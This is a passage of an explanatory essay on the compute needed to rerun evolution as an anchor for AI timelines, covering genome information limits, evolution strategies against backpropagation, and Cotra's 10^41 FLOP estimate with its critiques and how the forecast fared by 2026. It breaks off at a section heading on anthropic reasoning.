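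For humans, they assumed an effective population size (Ne) of 10,000 and a C of 0.03. The bound is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They consider this unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

Over the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, this rate gives at most 1.4 × 10^8 bits, or 18 megabytes. Kimura's rate gives about 70,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes. Per effective life, that is 0.06 bits at the first rate and 0.00003 bits at Kimura's. The true value could be anywhere in this range or below it, but in either case selection needed many lives to gain a single bit.

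### How much a genome can hold

Mutation constantly erases information, so a genome can only hold as much as selection can restore. Watkins calculated the limit for organisms that reproduce without sex. Let L be the number of positions in the genome, μ the chance that a position mutates in one generation, and p the fraction that match what selection favours. The argument has three steps:

1. With only two versions of each position, random change pushes p towards one half. Mutation lowers p by about 2μ(p − ½) per generation.
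2. Clones differ only by their new mutations, so p varies between them by about √(μ/L). The best of N clones is about √(2 ln N) times that far above the average.
3. In the long run the gain from breeding only the best clone must equal the loss. A long genome with p just above one half holds about (2/ln 2) × L × (p − ½)² bits, and substituting the balanced value of p gives about ln(N)/(μ ln 2).

The length of the genome cancels out, and population size appears only in a logarithm, as in the formula for interference. With the human mutation rate of 1.2 × 10^-8 and a population of 10,000, the limit, ln(N)/μ, is about 8 × 10^8 bits. The human genome can hold about 6 × 10^9 bits. Enlarging the population to 100 million would only double the limit.

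Watkins found that with sexual reproduction, the ceiling is proportional to 1/μ² once the population exceeds about 1/(4μ). At the human mutation rate, this ceiling far exceeds what the genome can hold. He reached it with very long genomes in which selection favours each position only slightly, so that many unreliable positions together encode a message reliably.

Researchers disagree about whether real genomes are near the limit of the information they can hold. Shadrin and Parkhomchuk (2014), in *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity*, propose that all species are close to the maximum their mutation rate allows. Hledík and colleagues' calculations suggest that, for typical populations, genome length or some other factor sets a tighter limit than mutation does.

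### What a backward pass provides

A neural network calculates its output layer by layer, in a forward pass. If there is a formula for scoring the output, a method called backpropagation can then calculate how the score would change if each weight changed slightly. It works from the last layer to the first, in a backward pass, using the results from each layer to calculate those for the layer before it. Because it reuses results, the backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

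Estimating one gradient by trial and error, changing each of GigaFlow's six million weights in turn and measuring the score, would take about six million forward passes. A forward and a backward pass together provide the same information with about as much computation as three forward passes. Trial and error therefore takes about two million times as much computation, and this ratio grows in proportion to the size of the network.

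Changing all the weights at random in each trial is closer to what mutation does, but each trial still returns only one score. If the score rises, that trial alone doesn't show which changes helped.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies recover a gradient from such scores. They keep one set of weights, θ, and test a population of slightly altered copies. Each copy receives a list of random changes, ε, drawn independently for every weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiplied by a small number, σ. The estimate of the gradient is the average over N copies of:

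ε × score(θ + σε) / σ

To see why this works, suppose the score is locally a straight slope with gradient g. Then:

score(θ + σε) ≈ score(θ) + σ × (g1ε1 + g2ε2 + … )

Multiplying this by the first weight's random change, ε1, and averaging eliminates the score(θ) term, because ε1 is positive as often as negative. Every term that pairs ε1 with another weight's change disappears for the same reason. This leaves σg1 times the average of ε1². That average is 1, so dividing by σ gives g1.

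For example, take two weights with gradient (3, 1), and for simplicity let each weight change randomly by +σ or −σ. Changing the weights by (+σ, −σ) raises the score by 2σ, so that trial's estimate is (2, −2). Changing them by (+σ, +σ) raises it by 4σ, so the estimate is (4, 4). The two estimates average to the gradient, (3, 1), although neither trial measured either weight by itself.

The program uses the altered copies' scores to adjust the original weights, then discards the copies, which do not reproduce as organisms do. It also has an exact record of the changes made to each copy, whereas natural selection acts on outcomes without such a record.

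### How the noise grows with the number of weights

The terms that average to zero are still present in any finite number of trials. In a network with d weights, the estimate for each one includes noise from the other d − 1. For trials in matched pairs, which add the same random changes in one copy and subtract them in the other, Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the total error on a straight slope:

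expected squared error = (d + 1) / N × |g|²

N is the number of pairs and |g| is the length of the gradient. The noise is as large as the signal when N is about d. A single weight matrix in a language model can be 4,096 by 4,096, which makes d about 17 million. With 30 pairs, the noise is then about 750 times as large as the signal.

Until recently, hardware also kept populations small. Each copy needs its own random changes, which for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix means handling 17 million extra numbers per copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that builds each matrix of changes by multiplying two short lists of random numbers. For the same matrix, the lists contain 8,192 numbers in total. This made training more than a hundred times faster with large populations and billion-weight models.

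The changes in such a matrix depend on one another, which could have made the estimates much worse. Kaya and Hashemi found that this dependence increases the squared error by only 0.098% for a matrix 4,096 wide. They also constructed an artificial example where the method moves away from the best solution, but the distortion disappears when the changes are small.

### A population of a million

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population in the 2017 experiments by Salimans and colleagues was 1,440. The model's score is the average number of bits needed to specify the next byte given its predictions, so lower is better, and guessing at random would score 8.

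With the largest population, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. A population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones, although it processed the same amount of text at each step.

The two models both had six layers of the same width, and each training step used 16 sequences of text. In most other respects the comparison is not like for like:

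- The evolved model was a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The other was a Transformer, the design behind most large language models.
- The evolved model used 8-bit whole numbers for its weights, and the Transformer used 32-bit decimals.
- The researchers trained the Transformer with plain gradient steps. Transformers usually learn much better with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight.
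- The evolved run with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that evolution strategies can train a language model from scratch and that extra computation can partly replace extra text. It does not suggest that random trials are as efficient as gradients. The figure of 180 for the gradient's advantage is rough because the two models and their final scores differ.

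Still, training took far fewer resources than the model's roughly 4.9 million weights might suggest. Comparing each pair of copies showed only which one did better or that they tied, so half a million pairs can supply at most about 830,000 bits per step, while a backward pass gives a slope for every weight.

Adding copies also stopped helping when there was too little text to learn from. With only four sequences per step, a population of about a million copies did no better than one of about 260,000.

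### Why 30 copies can be enough

Evolution strategies need only a small population to further train a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes a 2025 study that used only 30 copies of the model, although researchers had long assumed that the method needed thousands.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 altered copies per step. For much of the run, all 30 copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving.

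Large random changes damage the model by a similar amount in almost every direction. The program compares the copies only with one another, so this shared damage cancels out, and the remaining differences show which directions are less harmful. Averaging the changes from all 30 copies then keeps the useful part of each change, while the irrelevant parts partly cancel. The model improved more slowly when the researchers instead moved it a similar distance towards the single best copy. A population of clones in this position would make no progress, because selection would favour those without mutations.

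Even after averaging, the noise in each step was about √(7 billion / 30), or 15,000, times as large as the signal. This noise did little harm because changing the model's parameters in most directions hardly affected its performance. In the researchers' analysis, noise reduces the gain from each step by an amount proportional to the landscape's total curvature divided by N, the number of copies. Once N is large enough to make this loss small, adding more copies helps little, which happened at about 30 copies in the Sudoku task.

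The population an evolution strategy needs depends on how sensitive the model is to random changes, and the number of weights can be a very misleading guide to it. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the smallest of three models, with half a billion weights, needed the largest population. It got worse later in training with a population of 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For the other two models, which were three and six times larger, populations of 16, 32 and 64 gave much more similar results.

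Most of these results come from models that gradient training had already made capable. The exception is a small image-recognition network with 60,000 weights. Dailey and colleagues trained it from a random start with 16 copies and found the same effect. But Sarkar and colleagues found that large populations were essential for training language models from scratch.

The random movement may also erase abilities a model already had. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that this can happen to models trained with evolutionary strategies, and that earlier work had not examined the problem thoroughly.

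Better estimators reduce the number of trials needed. Kaya and Hashemi replaced matched pairs with single copies, comparing each copy's score with the average of the others. For the same number of trials, this halved the estimate's squared error in the layers of a language model. In 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, their method did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none.

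### How much gradients save in self-play

The argument that gradient learning is many orders of magnitude more efficient than selection relies on comparing one backward pass with millions of trials. That comparison is fair when a differentiable formula connects the weights to the score, as in predicting text. Most self-play has no such formula, because the score depends on a game that the program cannot differentiate.

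A self-play program must work out which actions led to a win and how to change its weights to make those actions more likely. A backward pass solves the second problem exactly. The program tackles the first by trying varied actions and observing the results, much as evolution strategies try varied weights.

Sparse rewards limit how much a learner can get from each game. A game whose only reward is a win or a loss gives at most one bit about which player did better. In Dota 2, that one bit would have to be the feedback for all of the game's time steps, about 20,000 of them. OpenAI Five's training avoided this problem by rewarding intermediate events. By contrast, a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every character.

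By this measure, one win-or-lose game supplies at most about 17 times as much information as the 0.06 bits per life in Hledík and colleagues' optimistic human case. If Kimura's rate is closer to the truth, the ratio is about 35,000. Both ratios are well below the two million obtained by counting weights. The comparison is loose because the program also observes how its world works during a game, and a program that learns to predict rewards can use some of that information.

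Sparse rewards are a problem for evolution strategies too. If the score is simply right or wrong, both copies in a pair may get the same result, so the pair gives no information about which direction is better. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest useful population. If 90% of pairs tie, 29 pairs are needed for a 95% chance that at least one differs. If 99% tie, 299 are needed.

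The most direct evidence on sparse rewards comes from language models learning to solve problems, where the reward depends on the final answer. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO, a common gradient method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. On the arithmetic game Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. Part of the reason was that EGGROLL has no backward pass, which left enough memory for the GPU to generate 1,024 answers at once instead of 64.

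The gradient's advantage can disappear when the reward is sparse, even in a model with more than a billion weights, although this experiment was not self-play and the model had already learned language from gradients. With dense feedback, gradient learning could plausibly need many orders of magnitude fewer trials than selection, but this may not hold for every self-play run.

Another objection is that gradients follow only local slopes, so they may lead to a low peak and stop there. Evolution strategies use scores from slightly further away, averaging them over nearby designs, which can smooth out small bumps. Sarkar and colleagues proved that in very large networks this estimate approaches the ordinary gradient if the random changes are small enough, so the difference mostly disappears. Natural populations can sometimes cross a fitness valley, but this can take millions of generations.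 The objection therefore counts against gradients only where evolution had time to make such crossings.

Selection has a clearer advantage for discrete choices, which have no gradient to follow, such as whether an animal has four limbs or six. It can also improve how an animal learns. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) trained each network in a population by gradient steps and selected those that did best afterwards. The next generation inherited slightly changed copies of the selected networks' weights from before training. After 4,000 generations, the networks still performed no better before training, but they learned a simple classification task in 148 rounds of training, compared with 1,597 for networks without this history.

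The 4,000 generations took far more computation than they saved on that one task, and the networks were tiny. Such an inherited head start is worth the computation when many individuals use it, as the members of a species do.

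## Turning evolution's search into a compute estimate

The evolution anchor for human-level AI is the product of three numbers: the number of animals alive at a time, the amount of computation each one's nervous system does per second, and the number of seconds since nervous systems appeared. Only the last is known to within a factor of ten.

The estimate counts nervous systems because testing usually takes the most computation in an artificial evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evaluating a mutated brain probably requires simulating how it develops, learns and behaves.

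### Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count

Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^19 insects, each with a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to account for other animals, from copepods (tiny crustaceans) to mammals, which gave an estimate of 10^25 neurons alive at any one time.

This figure is deliberately generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Rosenberg and colleagues' soil surveys fit a lower total of 10^18 insects. At 5,000 neurons each, those insects would have 5 × 10^21 neurons, 1/200 of the number Shulman and Bostrom allowed.

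They then imagined squeezing a billion years of this activity into a computer run of one year, so the computer has to work a billion times faster than life did:

required speed = 10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

The answer depends mostly on how detailed the model of a neuron is.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
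| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of the range matches their inputs, but the bottom does not, because their least compute-intensive neuron model gives 10^34. A figure of 10^31 would require a neuron model that does one operation every 1,000 seconds, and they describe no model that uses so little compute.

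The slip makes little difference to their conclusion that a straightforward rerun of evolution was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude, reaching only 10^31 FLOP/s.

A ten-year run needs only a tenth of the speed of a one-year run but the same total computation, so the total is the better figure to compare with training runs. Multiplying the one-year speeds by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the totals in the last column of the table, which range from 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP.

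### Cotra's 10^41 FLOP

The best-known version of the estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. TAI means software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Her calculation relies on nematodes, a group of mostly microscopic worms. Estimates of how many are alive range from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took 10^21. The best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she allowed 10,000 FLOP/s per worm, or 10^25 FLOP/s for all of them. Today's humans come close to that, at 7 billion people × 10^15 FLOP/s = 7 × 10^24. But for most of the past there were no humans and then very few, while tiny animals were probably always about as common as now. She therefore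 treated the average ancestor as a worm:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The first number is rounded from the 600 million years since animals split from their nearest relatives, which is about 1.9 × 10^16 seconds. The rounding introduces an error of about a factor of two, which hardly matters with inputs this rough.

With the arithmetic corrected, the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range is 3 × 10^41, which is close to the other estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because one estimate counts insects and the other counts worms. It also holds only if Shulman and Bostrom's least compute-intensive neuron model is good enough.

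Cotra used six anchors, including the evolution anchor. Some of the others depend on what she calls the horizon, roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one human growing up, with a large margin added | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
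| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training is no more efficient than natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. She thought someone could reasonably assign it 25%, but did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

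The evolution anchor is therefore a soft upper bound. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the whole method on similar grounds, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard.

Cotra was confident mainly because machine learning had already produced decent vision and movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. She also thought that natural populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed. Luck also often decides which animals breed, whereas programmers could design tests less affected by chance.

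These are reasons to expect a figure below 10^41, yet she kept her estimate centred there, with a long tail towards smaller values. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and she knew she had left things out, such as the chemistry inside the cells of early animals. She described leaving the number unchanged as "an easy fudge" to make up for that.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

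In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere objects that a simulation of every neuron in history would still lack the things those neurons were responding to. An artificial evolution would have to keep track of a world as well as simulate brains, just as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had to keep track of the board and run its network.

Nobody knows how detailed that world would have to be. Sempere suggests the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware that can do about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, as a low reference point. He thinks simulating a whole planet with a complex atmosphere might need far more computing power than existing supercomputers can provide.

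Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed the criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, written during a 2023 mentorship programme, and estimated both ends of the range. Running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a supercomputer that models the global atmosphere for the same time would take about 4 × 10^29. Even the larger figure is less than a hundred-billionth of 10^41.

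That makes the problem look smaller than it is. One copy of Minecraft would have to serve 10^21 worms, and a weather model contains no soil to push through and no bacteria to eat. If every worm needed a Minecraft of its own, the total would be:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms × 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s = 5 × 10^48 FLOP

This is 50 million times Cotra's estimate. A single world shared by all the animals would take much less compute. Earth has about 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, so using as much compute for the world as for the brains would provide 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or one Minecraft for every 25 square metres. That would only double the total for the brains alone. The estimate therefore depends on whether the compute for the world grows with its area or with the number of animals in it.

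In a review of Cotra's report, summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin adds that the animals would need simulated bodies, with senses and limbs to connect each brain to its surroundings. She thinks simulating the world and the bodies could take up a significant fraction of the computation. Even if it took 90%, the estimate would rise from 10^41 to 10^42, which is a modest correction on this scale.

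Cotra expected environments to need much less compute than the agents in them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a purpose-built environment could even be better than a copy of nature, for instance by rewarding abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. There is a limit to this, since Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents developed fewer strategies in a simpler world.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. For example, they found it hard to say whether such a world could leave out microbes too small for any animal to see, given how much microbes have affected human evolution.

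At the far extreme, the blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes simulating life atom by atom. Ahuja and Schmidt multiply 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, a factor of a million for other life and the surroundings, 10^16 seconds, and one FLOP per atom per second, which gives 10^60 FLOP. This is not a real upper bound, because one operation per second is far too few to simulate an atom and the factor of a million is a guess. It also isn't clear why evolving a better brain would require simulating individual atoms.

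### Bounds from sunlight

The planet's energy supply offers a way to limit the total without counting animals. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate by Ege Erdil that treats the Earth as a computer powered by the sun. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Under Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is smaller at lower temperatures. At 3 degrees above absolute zero the minimum is about 3 × 10^-23 joules, so a year of sunlight could pay for 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made four reductions:

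- a factor of 100, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero and not 3;
- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because one FLOP probably takes that many erasures;
- a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, because real physical systems fall well short of Landauer's limit;
- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because most sunlight does nothing for evolution.

That leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil took 10^36, which over a billion years makes 10^45.

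Crockford's carbon figures provide a check on the last reduction. Sugar stores roughly 40,000 joules per gram of carbon, so life captures about 8 × 10^21 joules a year by fixing 200 billion tons of carbon. That is one five-hundredth of the sunlight, which is within Erdil's range.

To get a tighter bound, Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human being. They assumed that the average joule of sunlight produces less computation than a joule of human food. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the energy consumption of the brain alone, and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's. They recommend the second figure in place of Cotra's 10^41.

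Their stated method does not seem to give these numbers. A brain uses about 20 watts and, on Cotra's estimate, does 10^15 FLOP/s, so it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP out of each joule. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules. The product is:

4 × 10^33 joules × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

This is about three million times the published figure. The discrepancy may come from confusing years with seconds. Dividing the corrected result by 500, to account for sunlight that life never captures, gives 4 × 10^44, close to Erdil's 10^45.

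At a human brain's efficiency, Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would take 200 billion watts, a little under a thousandth of the power that photosynthesis captures. Nervous systems could quite plausibly use that share, so this version of the energy argument is consistent with her estimate but doesn't narrow it.

An energy bound also doesn't limit how much energy a simulation needs. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. Modelling a splash of water on a computer, for example, takes more energy than the splash.

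Lloyd and Reilly count molecular operations instead of FLOP and arrive at 10^50 to 10^52. Their total can't be compared with 10^41 FLOP without an estimate of how many FLOP a molecular operation is equivalent to, and most of the operations may be irrelevant to evolving a brain.

Even for brains, the conversion to FLOP/s is very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which estimates for the human brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If estimates for a worm's neurons are as uncertain, Cotra's total could be off by several orders of magnitude in either direction, even before counting the compute needed to simulate an environment.

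### How much of the search was waste

Unlike an engineer, natural selection did not aim at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list some of the resulting waste. Dangerous surroundings shorten lives, which leaves less time to benefit from learning. The same lethal mutations keep occurring. Similar mutations also tend to have similar effects, which a programmer could use to predict which ones are worth trying, but selection cannot.

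They thought that avoiding such waste could save many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for saying whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. This uncertainty is larger than any of the others, and it leaves their original question open because they thought rerunning evolution might require savings of up to 30 orders of magnitude.

A human-sized brain running for 25 years, about one generation, performs 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If a one-day test identified the better brains just as reliably, each trial would need about 9,000 times less compute. But some abilities may not show up in a day. Cotra gave the long-horizon anchor 15% weight because skills like learning a trade over several months may be what natural selection favoured, and testing them might also take months.

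Replacing selection with gradient learning can also save compute, because gradient learning can need many orders of magnitude fewer trials when feedback is dense. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the critics Ahuja and Schmidt list, argues that evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient by comparison that the anchor deserves a weight of 3% instead of 10%. The lower weight doesn't change the 10^41 estimate, but reflects his view that AI is unlikely to need nearly that much compute.

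### Counting only human ancestors

Population genetics suggests cutting the estimate more specifically, by leaving out animals that were not human ancestors. Nearly all of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP comes from worms, which were part of human ancestors' environment rather than of the search that changed the human genome. The same goes for Shulman and Bostrom's insects. By their figures, the humans alive at any one time before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total, less than a ten-millionth of the 10^25 in their calculation.

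For the human lineage alone, over the 6 million years (1.9 × 10^14 seconds) since the split from chimpanzees and with an effective population size of 10,000, the total is:

10^4 people × 10^15 FLOP/s × 1.9 × 10^14 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^33 FLOP

This is 50 million times less than 10^41, but it is much too low as a total because it starts from the ape brain and leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced it.

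The table extends the count back to the first neurons. The vertebrate row again uses a guessed effective population of 100,000. Its lower figure assumes every ancestor had a mouse-sized brain, which performs about 10^12 FLOP/s by Cotra's figures. Its upper figure assumes every ancestor, including fish, had a human-sized brain.

| Period | Animals at a time | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
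| First neurons to early vertebrates, 100 million years | 10^12 (a guess) | 10^4 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Early vertebrates to the split from chimpanzees, 500 million years | 10^5 | 10^12 to 10^15 | 2 × 10^33 to 2 × 10^36 |
| Since the split, 6 million years | 10^4 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^33 |

The sum is between about 4 × 10^33 and 2 × 10^36 FLOP. The worm-like ancestors, which make up most of Cotra's total, contribute almost nothing here because a single species has far fewer members than all the world's nematodes combined.

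Real populations are usually larger than their effective size. Multiplying by ten to account for this gives at most 2 × 10^37, which is still 5,000 times smaller than Cotra's figure.

Leaving out the other species is harder to justify, because many of them were evolving too. A rerun could perhaps replace most of them with simple stand-ins, but if rivals with brains were essential, the estimate has to include their computation.

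A deeper objection is that the human lineage is easy to pick out only with hindsight. Among the early vertebrates, nothing distinguished the population of small fish that would lead to humans from the others. If most lineages that start out this way never lead to high intelligence, rerunning just one would probably produce another fish, and a fair account of the search has to include the other lineages as failed attempts.

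Cotra's total is enough compute for between 50,000 and 25 million reruns of human ancestry. Whether the low or high end of the scale is more realistic depends on how often a rerun would succeed, which depends on how lucky Earth was.

10^41 is probably too high even as a count of attempts. In Weissman and Barton's model, increasing the population from 10^10 to 10^12 animals would multiply the computation by 100 but speed up adaptation by only a few per cent. That supports Cotra's suspicion that natural populations were too large to be an efficient use of computation.

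The figure for the last 6 million years is almost the same as Cotra's genome anchor, 3 × 10^33 FLOP, partly because both calculations multiply something like a billion trials, each lasting years, by the compute needed to run a large brain. The genome anchor assumes a model with about 750 million adjustable numbers, one for each byte in the genome, and very roughly one trial several years long for each number. The human lineage had 2.4 billion effective lives.

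The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through the brains themselves. Cotra doubted that engineers could soon do the same. A model of this kind would perform millions of operations per parameter at every step, whereas ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100. She also calculated that if such designs were within reach, about $2 million would have been enough to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do, but nobody had such a model in 2020.

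### How 10^41 compares with training runs

The table compares these totals with some actual training runs. The last column shows how long Cotra's 10^21 worms would take to do the same amount of computation.

| | FLOP | Time for all the worms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, gradient steps only (2019) | 6.7 × 10^22 | 0.007 seconds |
| AlphaStar (2019) | about 10^23 | 0.01 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 seconds |
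| A leading model at the end of 2026, extrapolated | roughly 2.5 × 10^27 | 4 minutes |
| Human lineage since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10^33 | 6 years |

Ahuja and Schmidt quote the GPT-4 figure from the research group Epoch AI. The 2026 figure is a projection, made by assuming that computation for the largest runs has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-4 came out. That is the recent growth rate according to Epoch AI's data. The projection could easily be several times too high or too low.

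OpenAI Five's training run would have to be about 10^18 times larger to match the evolution anchor, and the 2026 model's about 40 trillion times larger. At 3.6-fold growth a year, training runs would match the anchor in 24 years. They would pass 2 × 10^36, the upper estimate for human ancestors alone, in 16 years. Shulman and Bostrom expected that even a century would not be enough, mainly because they were extrapolating the power of ordinary computers. Since then, companies have also spent far more on each run, but spending cannot keep growing at the same pace for decades.

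Evolution got far less out of each FLOP than engineers do. If ability depended only on the amount of computation, all these models would be no cleverer than the first animals with neurons. Cotra made this point about AlphaStar, which became an expert at StarCraft II using less than one second's worth of evolution's computation. Ahuja and Schmidt make it about GPT-4, which by that measure should be about as capable as a worm.

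It is hard to tell how much less, because the models did not start from nothing. GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. A language model can learn an argument from a book without repeating the search that produced someone able to write it. OpenAI Five had no human games to copy, but it only had to learn Dota 2. No training run has yet shown how much compute it takes to produce general intelligence without drawing on intelligence that already exists.

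### How the forecast fared

Cotra combined her anchors with assumptions about falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms, and arrived at a median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which her forecast was the second most common source that people deferred to on this timing, after their own inside view.

By 2026 Cotra's forecast looked too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 30% more effective every year, but the real improvement was about 200% a year. The forecast also underestimated growth in computation itself, by a smaller margin. Effective computation, which combines the two, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

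The low figure came largely from one 2020 study of image recognition. It found that matching AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less computation seven years later, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score than on a broad goal. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research suggested the opposite, that algorithms progressed much faster on the hardest tasks than on AlexNet's, which was easy and had little left to improve. Cotra had acknowledged that she had studied this input least.

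Errors in a growth rate compound, so this one greatly distorted the forecast. Starting from the 10^23 FLOP that trained GPT-3 in 2020, effective computation growing 3.6-fold a year would reach 10^41 in 32 years. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take 17 or 18. Neither rate is likely to hold for that long, but the difference between them affects the forecast more than most of the disputes over environments and worms do. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

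Astral Codex Ten gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's report gives 10^41. The larger number matches Erdil's sunlight estimate, so the two may have been mixed up.

The discrepancy does not affect the explanation for the late date, because the evolution anchor had little influence on the forecast. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. For the same reason, a forecast that came out decades too late is not evidence that 10^41 was wrong. Testing that figure would require trying to evolve intelligence from scratch, which nobody has tried at anywhere near the necessary scale.

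Critics had also attacked the whole approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that progress comes from new kinds of algorithm, so the computation needed by the algorithms of 2020 is little help in predicting when AI will arrive. Ahuja and Schmidt, borrowing an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, compare the method to a Victorian forecasting space travel by extrapolating the size of ships. A post on Astral Codex Ten argued that, as of early 2026, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared, and progress had been about as smooth as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also said the 2050s were too late, because researchers would find something better if existing methods were going to take that long, and he seems to have been right about the date.

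Hobbhahn's criticism of the model has also held up well. Cotra used a single number for the speed of algorithmic progress, and Hobbhahn warned that this made the forecast overconfident. By 2026, many forecasters favoured dates so early that the model had given them less than a 10% chance.

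## Whether Earth's single success understates the difficulty

The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP measures a search that succeeded, and one success is weak evidence that the same amount of search would normally be enough. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, all observers would see a history in which it evolved, because the other planets would have no observers. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

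In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so the sonar of bats and dolphins is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. People could not live on a planet where intelligence had failed to evolve, so their own intelligence is not the same kind of evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

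Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, human-level intelligence takes extreme luck and evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. In the other, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life get there. In both scenarios, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors. But in the first, an engineer who repeated the whole of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

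### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

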